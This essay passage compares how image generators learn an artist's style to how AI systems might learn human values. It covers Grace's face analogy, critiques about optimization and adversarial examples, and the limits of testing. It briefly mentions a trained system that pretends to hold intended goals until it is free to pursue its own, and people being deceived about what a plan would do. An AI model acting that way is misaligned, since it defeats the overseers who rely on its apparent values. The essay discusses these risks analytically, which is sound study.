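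Gwern argues that a generator retrained without the *Mona Lisa* could probably still produce something very like it, because countless parodies would remain in the training data. He concludes that anyone who wants to know what the painting contributed must also remove the works derived from it. Similarly, a generator might learn Krog's manner mostly from her followers, so a good imitation of Krog doesn't prove that the generator learned the style from her pictures.

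### From learned faces to learned values

Nobody gave image generators a specification of the human face either, and this has become part of an argument about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In 2009, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. In his example, a powerful system with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

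Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned this as part of a longer list of gaps in the case that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. Her argument has roughly four premises:

1. People struggle to specify complex things from memory. A child drawing a face may forget the nose.
2. Models that learn faces from many examples almost never make that kind of mistake.
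3. A system could learn human values from examples too, with errors that are similarly small.
4. Small errors in values need not be catastrophic.

If these premises hold, a system trained on examples could end up with acceptable values even though nobody had written them down. To support the second premise, Grace shows eight faces from a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist. She did not select them for quality, though she admits that she once saw a face made of neon green goo. She also thinks the word "fragile" is misleading. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but that doesn't show that a slightly inaccurate nose would ruin it. Leaving out boredom is also a large change, so it is little evidence about the effect of small ones.

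She supports the fourth premise by arguing that people's values already differ. Even one person might reach different conclusions after reflecting on two separate occasions. Acceptable values therefore span a range, and a system's values might fall within it without exactly matching anyone's.

Grace says the third premise holds only if training doesn't accidentally produce a system that pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. Such a system's real values could be almost anything, and the comparison with faces would fail. She presents the argument as a gap that others may be able to fill, and doesn't claim to have shown that AI is safe.

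Her example is faces, and styles would support the analogy less well, because some of the early generators' imitations had no flaw as obvious as a missing nose but looked as much like a similar artist's work as like the intended artist's. This shows that a model can learn the common features of a category very well and still miss what is specific to one member, which matters if the aim is to learn what particular people care about. It doesn't show that a system would learn values as imprecisely.

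### Typical samples and extreme ones

Critics replied that typical samples are the wrong test. A face generator produces faces like those in its training data, but a system that acts on learned values would search for the action that scores highest by those values, and that action may resemble nothing it was trained on.

A style score can be accurate on real paintings and still be a poor guide to imitation. Suppose Krog's strokes are usually about 5 millimetres wide and other painters' are about 2. A program trained to tell them apart could learn a score that rises with stroke width. It would be right about nearly every real canvas, but the picture with the highest possible score would be a single stroke covering everything, which nobody would attribute to Krog. A milder problem occurred when Gatys and colleagues gave style too much weight and got a texture with hardly any of the photograph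 left.

Defenders of the analogy answered that modern generators don't maximise a score in this way. They combine it with a sense of what real pictures look like. Suppose the widths of Krog's strokes follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 millimetres and a standard deviation of 1. A program could then choose the width $t$ that maximises

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(t-5)^2 + w\,t$$

The first part penalises widths that are improbable for Krog, and the second rewards a high style score with weight $w$. The best width is $5 + w$ millimetres. A weight of 1 gives 6 millimetres, which is still plausible, but a weight of 50 gives 55 millimetres, which is wider than most house-painting brushes. The penalty therefore keeps the width plausible only when $w$ is small.

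The defenders suggested that an AI system could plan in the same way, by sampling from realistic plans and favouring good ones. The critics objected that this works by giving up quality for familiarity. That matters little for faces, because a good face is also a typical one, but the best plan for an unprecedented problem may have to be unusual. One critic predicted that a generator trained on everything except faces, then steered by a face detector, would produce nightmarish faces or none. Nobody in the exchange tested this with an experiment.

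Another objection is that learning values is different from pursuing them. A capable system might model human values accurately, as it might model chemistry, and use the model only to predict what people will do. Face generation shows only that a model can learn a complicated pattern, so it offers no evidence on this point. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argued in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, a point-by-point reply, that the values of AI systems could differ from human ones by more than people commonly acknowledge.

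The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) agrees with Grace that leaving out one crucial thing now seems a less likely failure. It gives the example that English speakers put adjectives in a fairly strict order, and language models follow it although nobody programmed the rule. But it argues that a function can be right about nearly every natural input and still be unsafe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones.

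Its evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. The usual defence is to train the classifier on such images with their correct labels so that it learns to resist them.

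Guy Gaziv and colleagues tested classifiers trained in this way. They measured the size of an alteration as the square root of the summed squared changes in the pixels, a scale on which two ordinary photographs differ by about 130. Alterations of up to 30 that changed the classifiers' answers also changed what people saw when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds. Random alterations of size 30 had no effect on people. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to change what the picture looked like to a person. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats this as a clue that better training may eventually bring a model's categories into line with human ones.

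The result is encouraging, but it covers only the classification of photographs under a limited range of alterations. A sceptic commenting on the essay pointed out that the defence requires a list of permitted alterations and correct labels for the altered versions. Nobody has either for a powerful system choosing among possible futures. The experiment also shows that small, carefully chosen changes can mislead people, which is a problem if people supply the labels.

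### Errors that show only in the output

Learning from examples also has a drawback, even if Grace is right. If a programmer writes a rule for drawing faces and forgets the nose, a colleague can find the mistake by reading the rule. But nobody can read what a generator has learned from examples of Krog's style, so its mistakes appear only when somebody happens to ask for a picture that reveals them.

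Even a test of many pictures can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of pictures, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen pictures shows it is $(1-p)^n$. For a fault in one picture per thousand, the chance that a test of a thousand pictures misses it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. This calculation also assumes that users will make the same kinds of requests as the testers. If the testers only ask for daylight scenes, they won't find out how the generator handles Krog's gaps at night.

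*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues which shows that even a large test can fail to reveal a network's errors. They trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres with the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. A correct boundary would run between the spheres in every direction. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet along most axes its boundary lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so it would misclassify some points. Random testing hardly ever finds such points, but a targeted search can.

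The researchers in that experiment knew the right answer and could inspect the whole boundary, but neither is possible with a painter's style. They can look for concepts inside the generator, but a plausible label may describe a different feature from the one the model uses, as probably happened with the Sargent painting. A new word for the style would make it easier to request but wouldn't show what the generator had included in the style.

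The generator may also have learned things that no viewer would think to check. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a classifier put them in the wrong category, then labeled them with that category. A picture that still looked like a bird to people might be labeled "bicycle". A new network trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered ones. The alterations must have contained patterns that do help to identify bicycles, though people don't notice them. If Krog's photographed canvases share a faint pattern from one gallery's camera, a generator could similarly learn it as part of her style. An automatic judge trained on the same photographs might even give higher scores to images that contain it.

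The remaining check is to have people look at the results, which they can do without stating what they are looking for. Almost anyone can tell when a generated face looks wrong, but far fewer people know Krog's work well enough to spot a poor imitation of it. When ordinary viewers compared imitations of different artworks, they agreed only moderately on which one better captured the style of its original. When people judge a model's values instead of its style, they can disagree about what a good outcome would be, and they can also be deceived about what a plan would lead to. They can throw away a bad imitation after looking at it, but they can't undo some actions after seeing the results.
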